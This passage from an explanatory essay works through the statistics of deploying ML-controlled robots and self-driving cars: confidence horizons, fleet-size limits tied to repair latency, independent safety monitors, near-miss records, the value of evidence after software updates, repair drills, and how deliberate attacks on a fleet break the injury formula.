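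| Confidence beforehand that there are no dangerous faults | Confidence horizon, as a multiple of past operation |
|---|---|
| 7% | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.2 |
| 82% | 1 |
| 92% | 5 |

The calculation uses the most pessimistic assumptions compatible with that starting confidence, so the real prospects may be better.

A growing fleet uses up its horizon faster. Five vehicles working in a mine for 24 months accumulate 120 vehicle-months. With a starting confidence of 92%, the horizon is another 600 vehicle-months, which would last five vehicles ten years. If the operator instead adds ten vehicles a month, the horizon lasts only about ten months. Adding three a month for the first year and ten a month after that keeps the horizon above 15 months.

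Bishop and colleagues don't include repair time. A natural way to add it is to say that a maker shouldn't expand so fast that the horizon becomes shorter than the time the maker needs to recognise and repair a flaw. A ten-month horizon is ample for a maker that needs 60 days but too short for an air-gapped mine that installs updates once a year.

The formula for expected injuries leads to a similar rule without any starting confidence. After T hours without a serious injury, the 95% upper limit on h is 3/T. With at most 0.1 expected injuries during a repair, the largest acceptable fleet is therefore

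N = 0.1 × T ÷ (3 × u × L).

After a million clean hours, a maker whose robots work eight hours a day could run 69 of them if L were 60 days, or 694 if L were 6 days. The limit rises as the robots add clean hours, and a fleet kept at its limit doubles about every 21 × L days, which is roughly three and a half years when L is 60 days and four months when L is 6 days. A maker that wants to grow quickly therefore has a commercial reason to invest in faster repair.

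In Bishop and colleagues' method, a single accident removes the confidence that a car meets its safety target. That is sensible early on, since a serious accident in the first 100,000 km would be alarming if the target were one in 100 million km. It becomes too strict in a large fleet, because even an acceptably safe car will eventually crash. A fleet that just meets that target has about a 10% chance of an accident in its first 10 million km. The maker then has to estimate the accident rate with ordinary statistics, which takes many more kilometres.

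### Limits that do not depend on the model

A limit on speed or force lowers the danger from every flaw in the model, including flaws nobody has found. Feng and colleagues point to ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that work beside people. Engineers can set speed and force limits from its tables, which list how much force, pressure and energy different parts of the body can tolerate.

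Separate limits can also make testing practical. Suppose the robots in the first example have an independent safety monitor that stops the arm before a dangerous contact, and that it catches 99% of the model's dangerous errors. The model itself can then make up to about 2 dangerous errors per million hours, rather than 2 per 100 million. Showing that it meets this limit takes about 1.44 million test hours without a dangerous error, which 100 robots could complete in 600 days. By the rule of three, 300 staged trials without a miss would show that the monitor catches at least 99% of dangerous errors.

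The calculation works only if the errors in those trials resemble the ones the model really makes. A monitor that uses the same camera as the model may miss a kneeling person whom the model also misses. Bishop and colleagues warn that a monitor's effectiveness can't be estimated separately from the vehicle it protects, so a maker can't test it once and reuse the result in every product. Retraining may also change the model's errors, so the trials have to be repeated afterward. A motor too weak to break a bone avoids this problem, because its force is limited whatever the model does.

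Such limits also help if the main safety argument turns out to be wrong. In Strigini's example, a separate reason to believe the risk can't exceed 1 in 10,000 would reduce the overall risk estimate from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100,000.

### Learning from near misses

Safety researchers call near misses leading indicators because they suggest, before accidents do, how safe a machine will be. Using them to recognise flaws reduces the k injuries more directly than any other measure in this section. If a flaw causes 50 near misses for every serious injury, and the maker recognises it after five near misses, the expected number of serious injuries before recognition is 0.1, compared with 1 if the maker waits for the first injury.

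A maker rarely knows the ratio of near misses to injuries, and an update may change it. A robot that starts braking earlier may have fewer near misses with people in front of it but more with people following close behind.

The maker also needs detailed records. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. In a hypothetical log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes twice without need and misses two real dangers. If the log listed only four failures, an assessor couldn't tell how many were missed dangers. Salako and Muhammad find that such coarse records can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when assessors try to be cautious.

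Classifying the events also takes work. If a car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may still have been unnecessary. Engineers have to simulate what would have happened without it, including how other people on the road would have reacted.

### Updates weaken old evidence

All this evidence loses some of its value when the software changes. Bishop and colleagues note that a maker can safely keep relying on the old record if there is convincing proof that the change did not reduce safety. They also warn that repairs to machine-learning systems may make the failure rate rise and fall without clearly improving.

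In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) calculate how much evidence gathered before a change in operating conditions should count afterwards. In their example, a self-driving car with unchanged software goes from winter to summer driving in the same city. An assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, and wants to know whether the car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 driving situations. Under cautious assumptions, 1,000 winter situations without a failure provide as much evidence as about 120 summer situations without one.

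Each additional winter situation adds less confidence that the car meets the target. With 200 clean summer situations, that confidence is at least 84.4% without any winter evidence and at least 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter situations. More winter driving barely raises it further, because winter driving can't show whether summer is different.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues plan to extend the method to software updates. If the same credit applied to a retrained model, which is only a guess, 144 million failure-free hours on the old version would count as about 17 million on the new one.

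The best compromise is probably to be able to update quickly but do so sparingly, and to release safety fixes separately from updates that retrain the model for new tasks, such as folding towels.

### A tested maximum latency as a condition of release

If the required margin depends on L, a maker shouldn't be able to choose an optimistic L and design for it. A regulator or a large customer could ask the maker to demonstrate its L before allowing sales. The maker would send a harmless update to its pilot fleet and measure how long the slowest units took to install it. It would also order a restriction without warning its staff, and check that every robot finished its current task safely before obeying.

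Those drills test delivery, but diagnosis and retraining often take longer. An independent tester could plant a fault in a copy of the model and measure how long the engineers take to find it, correct it and pass the usual tests. A real flaw may be harder to find or fix than the planted one, so adding some days to the result would be wise.

The measured L could then limit the size of the fleet. A maker that had shown an injury rate below 21 per 100 million hours could sell 10,000 robots if L were 6 days, but only 1,000 if L were 60 days. The maker would repeat the drills every year, because L tends to grow as robots age, change owners and lose their connections. If the maker failed a later drill, stopping new sales would usually be safer than switching off robots that people already depended on.

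Current rules include only parts of this. Even the FDA's non-binding 60-day target for medical devices covers only the time until the maker distributes the fix, not until it is installed on patients' devices.

The main risk of a strict limit is that makers would rush repairs. A company with 60 days to repair a model might skip regression tests on day 59 and release something worse. Counting effective days reduces that pressure, because a maker that imposes a good restriction uses up its allowance ten times more slowly. The drills would also be expensive for small companies, though a company that can't afford them may not be able to afford a real repair either.

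### Why the formula fails for attackers

The formula assumes that a flaw does harm at a steady average rate. Feng and colleagues describe the traditional distinction between safety, which deals with random faults, and security, which deals with deliberate attacks. An attack breaks the formula's assumption, because an attacker can wait until a flaw is present in as many robots as possible and then trigger it in all of them within minutes. h is zero until the attack, so 144 million test hours without incident give no information about this danger.

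The harm then depends on how many units the attacker can reach. If an attacker takes control of half of the 10,000 robots, and each hijacked robot has a 1% chance of seriously injuring a person, about 50 people are seriously injured before the maker can respond, and the formula's estimate of 0.1 injuries does not apply.

Latency still matters, because a patch may arrive before the attack. Suppose no robot has the fix until the repair is complete, and the chance of an attack is 1% on each day before then. The chance of an attack is about 45% with a 60-day repair and 6% with a six-day one, so expected injuries fall from about 23 to 3. But once attackers have a working tool and the daily chance is 50%, even a six-day repair leaves a 98% chance of an attack, so repairing ten times faster prevents hardly any injuries.

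Ordinary restrictions are also less reliable against an attacker. A rule that keeps robots away from stairs helps if they fall by accident, but an attacker who controls them can ignore it. Hardware limits still work, as do measures that keep one break-in from spreading, such as a separate key for each robot. If the maker's servers limit unusual commands to 100 robots an hour unless a second person approves more, an intruder on those servers could injure about one person in the first hour instead of 50.

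Accidents can also affect many machines at once. Seven Waymo cars drove into closed freeway lanes on the same day in May 2026, and a sudden snowfall could cause errors in every delivery robot in a city within an hour. The maker may recognise the flaw after one such event, but that event can already involve dozens of machines. Starting with small fleets in several cities with different weather limits the damage from a storm but does little against an attacker who can reach every machine over the internet.
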